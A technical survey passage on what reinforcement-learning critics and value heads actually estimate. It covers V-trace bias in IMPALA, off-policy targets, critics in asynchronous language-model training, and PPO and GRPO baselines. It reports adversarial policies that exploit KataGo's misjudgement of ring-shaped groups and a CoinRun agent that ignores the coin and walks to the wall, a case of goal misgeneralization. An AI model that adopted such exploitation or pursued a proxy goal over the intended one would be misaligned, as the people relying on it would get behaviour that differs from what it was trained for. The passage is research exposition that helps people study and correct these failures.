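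Reducing the bias doesn't guarantee better play. Double DQN raised the median score, but in Centipede it scored 21% of the human level, compared with 63% for DQN. Among Nagarajan and colleagues' variants, two fully separate networks reduced overestimation more than the shared network did, but improved less on Double DQN's typical score (23% against 31%). In tests on 11 games, giving each separate network its own replay buffer reduced overestimation further, but the agents played substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that each network then had to generalise better, since it never trained on the moves stored in the other's buffer.

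## Learning from other policies' data: whose performance is estimated

DQN learns partly from a replay buffer of moves that older versions of the agent made. Large training systems often learn from older versions even without a replay buffer, because some machines collect experience while others update the policy. The resulting value estimates may describe the older versions, the current one, or a policy that no version ever followed.

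### Actors that lag behind the learner

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) describes a system that processes up to 250,000 frames per second. Many programs, called actors, play the game while a central learner updates the policy. Each actor copies the learner's latest policy, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends back the states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities its policy gave to those actions. The learner may have updated its own policy several times before it uses this record. The actor's older copy is therefore the behaviour policy μ, and the learner's policy is the target policy π.

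The learner also trains a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. The learner makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. A critic trained on the recorded returns alone would learn V^μ, the value of the older copy. Espeholt and colleagues correct for this with a method called V-trace, which trains the critic towards the target

v_t = V(S_t) + Σ_{k=t}^{t+n−1} γ^{k−t} (c_t c_{t+1} … c_{k−1}) ρ_k δ_k

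where

δ_k = R_{k+1} + γ V(S_{k+1}) − V(S_k)

ρ_k = min(ρ̄, π(A_k|S_k) / μ(A_k|S_k))

c_k = min(c̄, π(A_k|S_k) / μ(A_k|S_k))

The temporal-difference error δ_k is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the current estimate. V-trace caps each action's importance-sampling weight, π/μ, at two levels, ρ̄ and c̄, where ρ̄ ≥ c̄. If the policies π and μ are identical and both caps are at least 1, every weight is 1. The target is then the sum of discounted rewards over n steps plus the discounted estimate for the state reached.

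The caps reduce noise. The product of the c weights determines how strongly an error at step k changes the estimate at step t. Without a cap, twenty ratios of 1.5 would multiply to more than 3,000. Lowering c̄ limits the products and slows learning but doesn't change the fixed point. The weighted error ρ_k δ_k averages zero in every state at the fixed point, and multiplying it by weights from earlier steps doesn't change that average.

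Lowering ρ̄ does change the fixed point. The old policy takes action a with probability μ(a|s), and V-trace multiplies the resulting error by min(ρ̄, π/μ), so the action's total weight is min(ρ̄μ, π). Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights form a policy:

π_ρ̄(a|s) = min(ρ̄ μ(a|s), π(a|s)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄ μ(b|s), π(b|s))

Espeholt and colleagues prove that V-trace converges to the value of π_ρ̄ if the values are stored in a table, the data keep covering every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. With no cap on ρ, π_ρ̄ is the current policy, and as ρ̄ approaches zero, its value approaches that of the old policy.

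### A success rate of 1/3 that no agent had

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between action a, which always fails, and action b, which always succeeds. The old policy picks b 10% of the time and the current policy picks it 80% of the time. In a hundred recorded attempts by the old policy, about 10 are successes with b and about 90 are failures with a.

To represent the current policy, each success should count 0.8/0.1 = 8 times and each failure 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 of a time. With ρ̄ = 1, the successes count only once each, for a total of 10, while the failures still add up to 20. The learned value is 10/30, or 1/3. Other caps give other values:

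| ρ̄ | Weight of b, min(0.1ρ̄, 0.8) | Weight of a, min(0.9ρ̄, 0.2) | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At ρ̄ = 1, V-trace estimates the competence of an agent that never acted, one that picks b a third of the time. The old agent succeeded 10% of the time, and the current one succeeds 80% of the time. More data would not correct this estimate. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) illustrates the problem with two policies that have opposite preferences. If one picks b 1% of the time and the other 99%, V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 converges to 0.5, whichever of them is the current policy.

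Espeholt and colleagues describe π_ρ̄ as lying between the old policy and the current one. This is true of the relative odds of any two actions, but with three or more actions the success rate can fall outside the range of both policies. Suppose that only the first of three actions succeeds. The old policy picks the three with probabilities 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, and the current policy with 0.41, 0.01 and 0.58. With ρ̄ = 1, each action's weight is the smaller of its two probabilities, so the weights are 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01. The learned value is then 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95, although each policy succeeds only about 40% of the time. This happens because V-trace favours actions that both policies take often, and the successful action is the only one they both take often here.

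These examples exaggerate the usual error, because a few updates rarely change a policy this much. If the old policy had picked b 79% of the time instead of 10%, V-trace would give 0.798, close to the correct 0.8. Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best, although it has the largest bias of the three. They judged the caps by how well the agents learned to play, and reducing noise can help learning more than the added bias hurts it.

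The bias matters more when the data are older. In another experiment, Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with a simpler method that weights the policy updates by π/μ but doesn't correct the critic. The two performed similarly without replay, but V-trace scored higher on four of five tasks when half of each training batch came from a replay buffer. Schmitt and colleagues found that agents using V-trace did much worse when they learned only from replay, but that making one-eighth of each batch fresh data was enough for stable learning.

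### Averages over an agent's past

Without correction, replay mixes the results of different policies. If half the recorded returns from a state come from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time and half from one that succeeds 80% of the time, the critic learns the average, 0.5. This underestimates the current agent if it has improved from 20% to 80%, and overestimates it if it has declined from 80% to 20%.

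*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) deliberately trains its critic this way. It fits one value function to a replay buffer and describes the result as an average of the past policies' values, weighted by how often each policy visited the state. If the weaker policy in the example had visited a state three times as often as the stronger one, the estimate there would be (3 × 0.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35. An improving agent tends to stop visiting states it has learned to avoid, so the estimates for those states may depend mostly on its weakest versions.

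### Which policy each target assumes

An algorithm can use data from an old policy to estimate the value of a different one. A record of a single step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Once the state and action are fixed, the reward and next state don't depend on which policy chose the action. Expected SARSA uses only these four items and averages over next actions under the target policy, so it learns that policy's value even from off-policy data, as Nagarajan and colleagues note.

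In the example, the old records are enough to learn that b is worth 1 and a is worth 0. Weighting these values by the current policy's probabilities gives an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the correct value for the current agent. This requires that the old policy tried both actions and that the algorithm recalculates the average whenever the policy changes. It also requires a value for every action, but IMPALA's critic estimates only state values, as do most critics for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

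Many agents instead use multi-step returns, which add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping. If the algorithm doesn't correct these returns, they include the consequences of the old policy's choices. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Dabney and Munos, 2019) shows that uncorrected n-step returns converge to the value of a policy that repeatedly follows the current policy for one step and then the old one for n − 1 steps. If a task requires b three times in a row, the current policy succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, but the three-step estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008.

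Despite this, some of the strongest Atari agents of the time used uncorrected returns. Rowland and colleagues explain their success as a trade-off. Uncorrected returns have a fixed-point bias, an error that would remain even with unlimited data, but they are less noisy than returns with full importance weights. The Retrace method also caps the weights, but it avoids the bias because it learns action values and, like Expected SARSA, averages them under the current policy.

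The bias can also shrink as the data come to reflect the current policy. *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studies an algorithm that averages uncorrected returns of different lengths, with a larger λ giving more weight to longer ones. If the behaviour policy is fixed, the algorithm converges to the value of the best policy that acts like the behaviour policy a fraction λ of the time. In the single-choice example with λ = 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. If the behaviour policy instead gradually follows the greedy policy, the algorithm converges to the optimal values.

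The table below compares common targets in a case where one forced move leads to the choice between a and b. All the records come from the old policy, and the estimates are for the forced move.

| Target | Policy assumed afterwards | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return | The old policy | 0.1 |
| SARSA with the recorded next action | The old policy | 0.1 |
| Expected SARSA with replay | The current policy | 0.8 |
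| Q-learning | Always the action with the highest estimate | 1 |
| V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 | π_ρ̄ | 1/3 |
| Uncorrected two-step return | The old and current policies in alternation, starting with the old | 0.1 |

If the records came from the current policy instead, every method except Q-learning would give 0.8.

### Delay and approximation

As in the cliff example, an estimate can lag behind a changing agent's performance even with fresh data. Suppose the agent's success rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and the estimate starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.8 with each update. After ten updates, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.59.

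Bootstrapping lengthens the delay. If the estimate for the state one step earlier trains towards this estimate instead of the final outcome, it reaches only 0.36 after ten updates, and the estimate one step before that reaches 0.24. With on-policy data and a table of values, the delay doesn't change the value they converge to, and after a hundred updates all three are within 0.002 of 0.8. But an agent's success rate changes during training. If it rose by one percentage point per update, even the estimate trained on final outcomes would settle about ten points below it.

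A neural network weakens the guarantee because it can't set each state's value independently. If the agent visits two states equally often, one with value 0.2 and the other 0.8, a network that can't distinguish them will learn 0.5 for both, even from perfect on-policy data. Bootstrapping can add to this error. Sutton and Barto give a bound for on-policy learning when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The mean squared error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error such an estimate could have, or 100 times when γ = 0.99.

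Even this limit does not hold for off-policy data. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the estimated value is w for the first of two states and 2w for the second, where w is a single learned weight. All rewards are zero, so both estimates should be zero. Suppose the data contain only moves from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update moves w towards 0.99 × 2w and so multiplies it by 1.098. After a hundred updates, w is more than 11,000 times its starting value. On-policy data would also include what happens after the second state, and those updates would bring w back down.

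Temporal-difference learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation with data from another policy, a problem known as the deadly triad. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which multi-step learning stays stable if the behaviour policy is close enough to the target policy, but notes that these conditions often fail in practice.

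### Asynchronous training of language models

Reinforcement learning for language models now has the same problem as IMPALA. Some answers take much longer to generate than others, so many systems update the model while older copies are still writing answers. Work from 2026 confirms that a critic trained on these answers without correction estimates the older copies' performance.

In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that recent methods usually correct how much each token counts in the policy update, but not the value estimates behind it. They prove that without a correction the critic's fixed point is V^μ, the value of the policy that generated the data, and that with the exact ratio π/μ it is V^π, the value of the policy being trained. Their own method keeps the ratio between 0.80 and 1.28, so its critic can converge to the value of a third policy, as V-trace can.

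This method has no bias as long as every ratio stays inside the interval, unlike V-trace with ρ̄ = 1. If the old policy picks b 76% of the time and the current one 80%, the method gives the correct value, 0.80, while V-trace gives 0.79. When the policies are far apart, the method's bias is larger than V-trace's. In the original example, where the old policy picks b only 10% of the time, it gives 0.15 and V-trace gives 1/3.

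Hu and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems with a code tool and another to answer questions with a search tool. Correcting the critic's targets raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% in mathematics and from 40.8% to 44.6% in search. These scores measure the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence that the critics became more accurate. Only the mathematics critic estimates a chance of success, because its rewards are 1 or 0 and are not discounted. In the search task, a correct answer earns 2 if the model searched and 1.1 if it didn't, and wrong answers also earn different amounts.

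A correction may also become outdated during use. At the start of each round of updates, *Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) uses V-trace to adjust old data to the learner's current policy. The policy then changes during the round, but the estimates still describe the version from the start. The method limits this mismatch by leaving out updates that would move the policy too far from the data.

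Several versions of a language model can each generate part of the same answer, so *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) records a version for each token. Suppose an old version plans a solution correctly 50% of the time and completes a correct plan 40% of the time, while the new version manages 90% and 80%. The old version solves 20% of problems and the new one 72%. If the system switches versions after the plan, the success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, which differs from the success rate of either version alone. A token-by-token correction can still handle such answers if the system stores the probability each token had when the model generated it.

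Another approach is to train the critic faster. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the critic twice for every policy update. Updating the critic twice rather than once raised the trained model's accuracy from 95.0% to 97.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 69.8% to 74.8% on the harder BeyondAIME. Developers also used the method to train the open model GLM-5.2.

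After about 400 training steps, the critic with two updates also had a higher explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), where R is the return and V the critic's estimate. Its estimates therefore followed differences between returns more closely. They could still be wrong for the current model, because adding 0.2 to every estimate would leave the explained variance unchanged, and because the returns in asynchronous training come from older copies of the model.

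Hou and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with the average of the last 128 rewards. When they changed which writing style earned a reward during training, this average adapted more slowly than the critic because, as in uncorrected replay, old data still counted toward the estimate. If the success rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the average is only about 0.5 after 64 new answers.

Some recent systems have no critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of four policy versions, and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. Their method centres the rewards within each batch, so it needs no estimate of how likely the model is to succeed from a particular point in an answer.

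## Go and CoinRun agents outside their training conditions

A value estimate that was accurate throughout training can still fail afterwards, because the agent may meet situations that didn't occur in training. Researchers have measured such failures in a Go program that faced an unusual opponent and in a video-game agent whose reward had been moved from its usual place. Both agents had stopped learning, so their estimates weren't lagging behind a changing policy.

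### What a self-play win estimate assumes

KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, KataGo usually runs a tree search through possible continuations for both sides, using the policy head to choose which ones to follow and the value head to evaluate the positions they reach. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions explored.

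The value head learns to predict whether each self-play game ended in a win or a loss. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, uses a cross-entropy loss for this. For one position it is

L = −1.5 [ z log ẑ + (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ) ]

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and 0 otherwise, and ẑ is the estimated chance of winning. If 70% of the self-play games from a position end in a win, the average loss is lowest at ẑ = 0.7. The target, z, is a Monte Carlo return, so no value estimate is used to calculate it.

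Recent versions of the program play both sides of these games, using search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's training since March 2023 has used 2,000 search visits for some moves and 350 for others. The value head therefore estimates how often recent versions of KataGo, searching about this much, would win against each other from a given position.

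In a two-player game, the value depends on both players' policies. Let V^{π,ν}(s) be the chance of winning from position s for a program that plays by π against an opponent that plays by ν. Self-play training aims at V^{π,π}, where the opponent is a copy of the program. The optimal value instead assumes the best play from both sides:

V*(s) = max_π min_ν V^{π,ν}(s)

Go has no randomness or hidden information, and White usually receives a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out ties. Every position is then either a win or a loss under perfect play, so V* is 1 or 0. An estimate of 0.7 can't be a correct optimal value, but it can be a correct self-play value because the players make mistakes and choose some moves partly at random.

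Deeper analysis on small boards moved many estimates closer to the fixed result under optimal play. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes new analysis of openings on a 9×9 board, under rules that allow draws. Most lines previously considered draws stayed draws, while the win rates for many inferior moves moved closer to 0% or 100%. Some other estimates swung widely, although the optimal values of those positions had not changed.

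On even smaller boards, the self-play and optimal values may coincide. KataGo wins every game as Black when it plays itself on an 8×8 board, and its developer regards 8×8 Go as tentatively solved. An accurate estimate there would not show which value the network had learned, as with the near-perfect walker on the cliff.

Suppose a program reaches a position where one unusual reply wins for the opponent and every other reply loses. A copy of the program finds this reply 1% of the time, while a specialised opponent always plays it. The program's chance of winning is 0.99 against the copy and 0 against the specialised opponent. The optimal value is also 0, because it assumes that both sides play perfectly. It overestimated the walker's results on the cliff, but in a game it can underestimate a player's results because real opponents may miss the best reply.

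### Forecasts against an unfamiliar opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. In one test, KataGo played without search, using b40c256-s11840935168, its strongest network at the time of their main experiments. The games followed the Tromp–Taylor rules, a computer Go rule set that KataGo had trained with. These rules score the board as it stands, whereas human players first agree on which stones are dead, so the winner can depend on the rule set.

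KataGo won 3 of 250 games, or 1.2%. After its last move in every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its network also predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

The opponent's value head was much more accurate, predicting that the opponent would win 98.6% of the games when it actually won 98.8%. The two programs have the same kind of network and training target, but the opponent learned from games against KataGo, so its value head estimated the chance of winning against KataGo. Wang and colleagues take its accuracy as evidence that neural networks can predict these results. They also report mean squared errors of 3.18 for the opponent and 49,742 for KataGo. These must be errors in the predicted score, because errors in a probability can't exceed 1, and they correspond to root-mean-square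 errors of about 2 and 223 points.

As with the Atari averages, the closeness of 98.6% and 98.8% doesn't show whether the estimates distinguished wins from losses, and three losses are too few to test this.

The missing search also matters, because KataGo's value head learned from games in which both sides searched. Without search, KataGo was weaker than the player its estimates described. When Wang and colleagues gave it eight visits per move, the same opponent won only 15% of the games, and with 32 or more visits the opponent could no longer exploit it. But the lack of search can't explain the 99.5% estimate after the last move, because KataGo had already made its mistake by then. A copy of KataGo with search would probably also have found the winning reply, which was only one move deep. If so, the estimate was wrong even as a forecast of self-play.

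KataGo also made large errors when it used search. Another opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones. A 99% forecast followed by a loss has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. On average, the error in these games did not come close to its self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

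The same opponent loses to human amateurs and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, on a public Go server. KataGo can therefore beat professionals and still lose to an opponent those professionals would easily beat. No single measure of playing strength would have predicted all of these results, so a forecast of KataGo's success has to specify the opponent.

### Misjudging the opponent or the board

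KataGo's errors have two possible explanations. Its estimates may have been correct for self-play but not applicable to these games, because the opponent was not a copy of KataGo. Or the network's estimates may have been wrong even for self-play. Wang and colleagues suspect that the games differed too much from those in training, which fits the second explanation. Having KataGo play a copy of itself from the same positions could distinguish the two. If the estimates were correct for self-play, KataGo would win about as often as estimated.

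For at least some positions, the evidence favours misreading. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, attributes many of the errors to a shortcut for deciding whether a group of stones is safe. The network seems to follow the stones in every direction and add up the group's sources of safety, such as adjacent empty points, so it counts the same points repeatedly when a large group forms a closed ring. The shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. This account is an informed guess about what the network computes, but lightvector had also found frequent errors on such groups in other Go programs.

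Tseng and colleagues constructed a position of this kind on an 11×11 board for a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position was 6.5%. The search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides, so the extra visits didn't change its assumption about the opponent. The estimate of 79.9% was therefore probably wrong for self-play too, at least between copies that use 2,048 visits.

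Wang and colleagues similarly compared the activations of KataGo's network on two positions that differed by one stone, and found strong differences in a few channels of layer 26. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on problem positions, differed from the original in the same channels. This again suggests that the error lay in how the network processed the board.

The unusual opponent still matters because it leads the game into positions that two copies of KataGo would rarely reach. A network can be badly wrong about such positions and still be accurate over almost all of its self-play games.

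### Retrained Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from problem positions. This gave the value head results from positions it had rarely encountered but left the assumption about the opponent unchanged. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues' original opponent won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. After further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

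Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against later versions of KataGo and against two programs of their own. One was an older KataGo network that they retrained over nine rounds, each time against the latest opponent. The other was the vision transformer.

| Program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
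| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo retrained over nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo retrained over nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds also changed what the value head was estimating. About 10% of the training data came from games against the latest opponent and the rest from self-play. Suppose the program wins 99% of the time from some position against a copy of itself and never against the opponent, and that the position is equally common in both sets of data. As with uncorrected replay, the value head would then learn the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Its estimate can be more accurate only if the position indicates which opponent the program is facing.

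Win rates are only indirect evidence about the value estimates. The opponent that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 3% against the May 2024 version, whose training had included positions from that opponent's games. The estimates therefore probably improved for positions similar to those in the new training data. But new opponents still found positions that the program handled badly, so the improvement didn't extend to every position of the same general kind, even though the differences between these positions are minor to human players.

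Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, measured more directly how well networks assess the board. They trained two networks on a million human games. One was a standard convolutional network, and the other also contained transformer blocks, which can relate distant parts of the board. An extra output predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On positions from 24 games that KataGo had lost, the mean squared error of these predictions was 2.58 for the standard network and 1.07 for the one with transformer blocks. Playing from these positions, the standard network lost 70% of its games and the other lost 24%.

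This output predicts ownership rather than the chance of winning, but misjudging who owns a large group would usually distort the predicted chance of winning too. An error of 1.07 is high, because if every point has a definite owner, a network that always answered 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of 1. A network that was always certain and wrong about a quarter of the time would also have an error of about 1, which would fit the 24% of games lost.

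### A critic that ignored the coin

In Go, only the opponent had changed, and the reward was still for winning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to a critic when the reward is no longer in its usual place. They used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

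The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. The actor network chooses moves from the screen image, and the critic makes its estimates from the same image. The actor depends on those estimates only during training.

In the training levels, the wall predicts the reward as well as the coin does. If γ is 0.99 and the agent always reaches the coin, the value is about 6.1 when the reward is 50 steps away and 9.0 when it is 10 steps away. A critic could learn these values from the distance to the wall alone, and its estimates of V^π would be accurate in every training level.

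When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They then examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly each part of an image affected the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

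If a level contains no coin, no policy can earn a reward, so V^π and V* are both 0. A critic that still gives the end of such a level the same high value overestimates both what this agent will earn and what any agent could earn.

### Past the highest value

In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent then kept moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through.

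The Bellman equation shows that such estimates can't be correct for this agent. On a step without a reward, the current-policy value must satisfy

V^π(s) = γ E[V^π(s′)]

where the average is over the next states under the agent's own policy. Since γ is at most 1, the value can't fall on average until a reward arrives. Suppose the critic gives 9 just before the wall and 5 just after it, with γ = 0.99. For an agent that always walks through and earns nothing on the way, the first estimate should be 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. This inconsistency would be visible even to someone who didn't know whether there was another coin further on.

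Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall. They argue that an actor consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. But a current-policy value is a forecast and does not set a goal for the actor. The critic's forecast was wrong because it did not reflect that the agent would walk on without a reward.

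That doesn't show that the critic had failed to follow the actor during training. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall, so the critic had no data on what the agent would do beyond the wall. Moving right and moving to the wall led to the same returns, so the actor and the critic could learn different rules without penalty.

More varied training can remove this ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it far less often in the test. This result concerns the actor, but learning about the coin would also have improved the critic's predictions, because the wall no longer perfectly predicted reward.

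### Are these ordinary errors of generalisation?

Any learned predictor can fail on data unlike its training data. A network trained to predict house prices in one city may predict them badly in another, but its output is still a prediction of house prices. Similarly, the failures in Go and CoinRun are evidence about how accurate the value estimates are, but they don't show what quantity is being estimated.

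For CoinRun, this objection is largely right. The critic was trained on the agent's own returns, and the wall predicted those returns well. The tests also don't distinguish current-policy value from optimal value, since both fall to 0 when the coin is gone. As with the cliff, a better test would change the agent, for example by making it clumsy enough to hit more obstacles. One criterion for self-evaluation is that the estimate responds to such a change. The CoinRun critic could not meet this criterion without further training, because its only input is the image.

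In Go, the objection applies to the misread positions but not to the assumption about the opponent. Even with unlimited self-play data, the value head in the earlier example would still learn 0.99 for the position that the specialised opponent always wins. That would be a correct estimate of V^{π,π}, with no generalisation error, but useless as a forecast of the match. More self-play can correct misread positions, but the value head would still be forecasting games against a copy of itself. To forecast games against the new opponent, it would need results from those games, which the opponent's own network had when it predicted 98.6%.

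## Critics in language-model training

A language model's critic usually trains on the model's own attempts and, unlike KataGo's value head, doesn't have to account for an opponent. Its training target is therefore close to the model's chance of success. But researchers who compared such critics with Monte Carlo estimates found that the critics often learned little beyond how often the model solves each question.

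### The chance of finishing correctly

When a language model solves a problem whose final answer a program can check, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, usually without discounting. V^π is then the probability that this model finishes correctly from the text so far. V* stays at 1 as long as a correct answer is still reachable, while V^π can change sharply from one line to the next.

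*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model in training. The model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution. The researchers had the model continue repeatedly from before and after the false statement, and its success rate was 0.992 lower when it started after the statement. The optimal value, V*, didn't change, because the model could still have corrected itself. In another answer, a correct counting step raised the success rate by 0.430.

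The chosen token fully determines the next state, so Q^π(s_t, a_t) equals V^π(s_{t+1}). The token's advantage, which measures how much it helped or hurt compared with the model's average choice, is therefore the change in the chance of success:

A^π(s_t, a_t) = V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)

### PPO's critic and GRPO's group average

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is typically a second model of similar size that outputs one number at each token. With a Monte Carlo target, PPO trains the critic to minimize the average of (V(s_t) − R)², where R is the final reward. As with KataGo's value head, this average is lowest when the critic outputs the true success rate of the policy that wrote the answers, which may be slightly older than the current policy.

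PPO then makes each token more or less likely according to its estimated advantage, and limits how far one update can go. The simplest estimate is R − V(s_t), the outcome minus the critic's estimate. A number subtracted from the outcome in this way is a baseline. Many systems also bootstrap, using generalised advantage estimation:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ_t is the temporal-difference error from V-trace, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave R − V(s_t). With a smaller λ, the result depends more on the critic's later estimates.

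Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each reward R_i with the group's mean and standard deviation:

Â_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and a group in which all answers succeed or all fail has no effect. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO and similar methods as the default in language-model training, partly because a full-sized critic doubles the memory needed.

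GRPO's group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π, but only at the question, before the answer begins. The value model V₀ also covers only that point. PPO and GRPO both compare an outcome with an estimate of the model's own success rate, but only PPO's estimate can change as the answer develops.

### What a baseline does

If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a question, V^π is 0.2. With V^π as the baseline, the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for a success and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for a failure. With the optimal value of 1 as the baseline, the advantage is 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, so the model learns only from its failures.

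On average, both baselines change the model in exactly the same way. This holds for any baseline b(s) that is fixed before the model chooses its action. The baseline's contribution to the average gradient is proportional to

Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no update can make every action less likely at once, and the baseline's effects cancel.

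To see this in numbers, reduce the model to a single weight θ, with a success probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) = 0.2. As θ rises, the log-probability of success rises at a rate of 0.8 and that of failure falls at a rate of 0.2. Each attempt contributes this rate times the reward minus the baseline:

| Baseline | After a success | After a failure | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
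| 0.2 (V^π) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 (V*) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |

Using V^π as the baseline gives less noise than using no baseline, but here V* gives only a ninth of the variance that V^π does, and a baseline of 0.8 removes the noise completely. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the best constant baseline as the average reward weighted by the squared size of each attempt's gradient. This equals the plain average if the reward and that squared size are uncorrelated. In the example, a success has a gradient four times as large as a failure's, so it gets sixteen times the weight. The example is probably unusual, since *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes V^π as giving almost the lowest possible variance.

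Evidence that PPO's baseline estimates the model's own success has to come from the critic's training target, because PPO can use a number as a baseline even if it doesn't estimate that success.

Bootstrapping places stricter requirements on the critic. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate for every token except the last is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and V(s_{t+1}) depends on the token chosen, so it is not a baseline fixed in advance. If the critic gives V^π exactly, this difference is the token's true advantage. If it gives V*, the difference is 0 as long as a correct answer remains reachable, so the false statement about x = 0 would receive no penalty.

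Even without bootstrapping, the baselines are equivalent only on average. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, note that a critic's errors still affect the gradient in a finite batch and can change which updates PPO clips. GRPO's average also depends slightly on the attempt it is used to judge, because it includes that attempt's reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average gradient by an eighth for groups of eight but doesn't change its direction.

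### Comparing critics with repeated continuations

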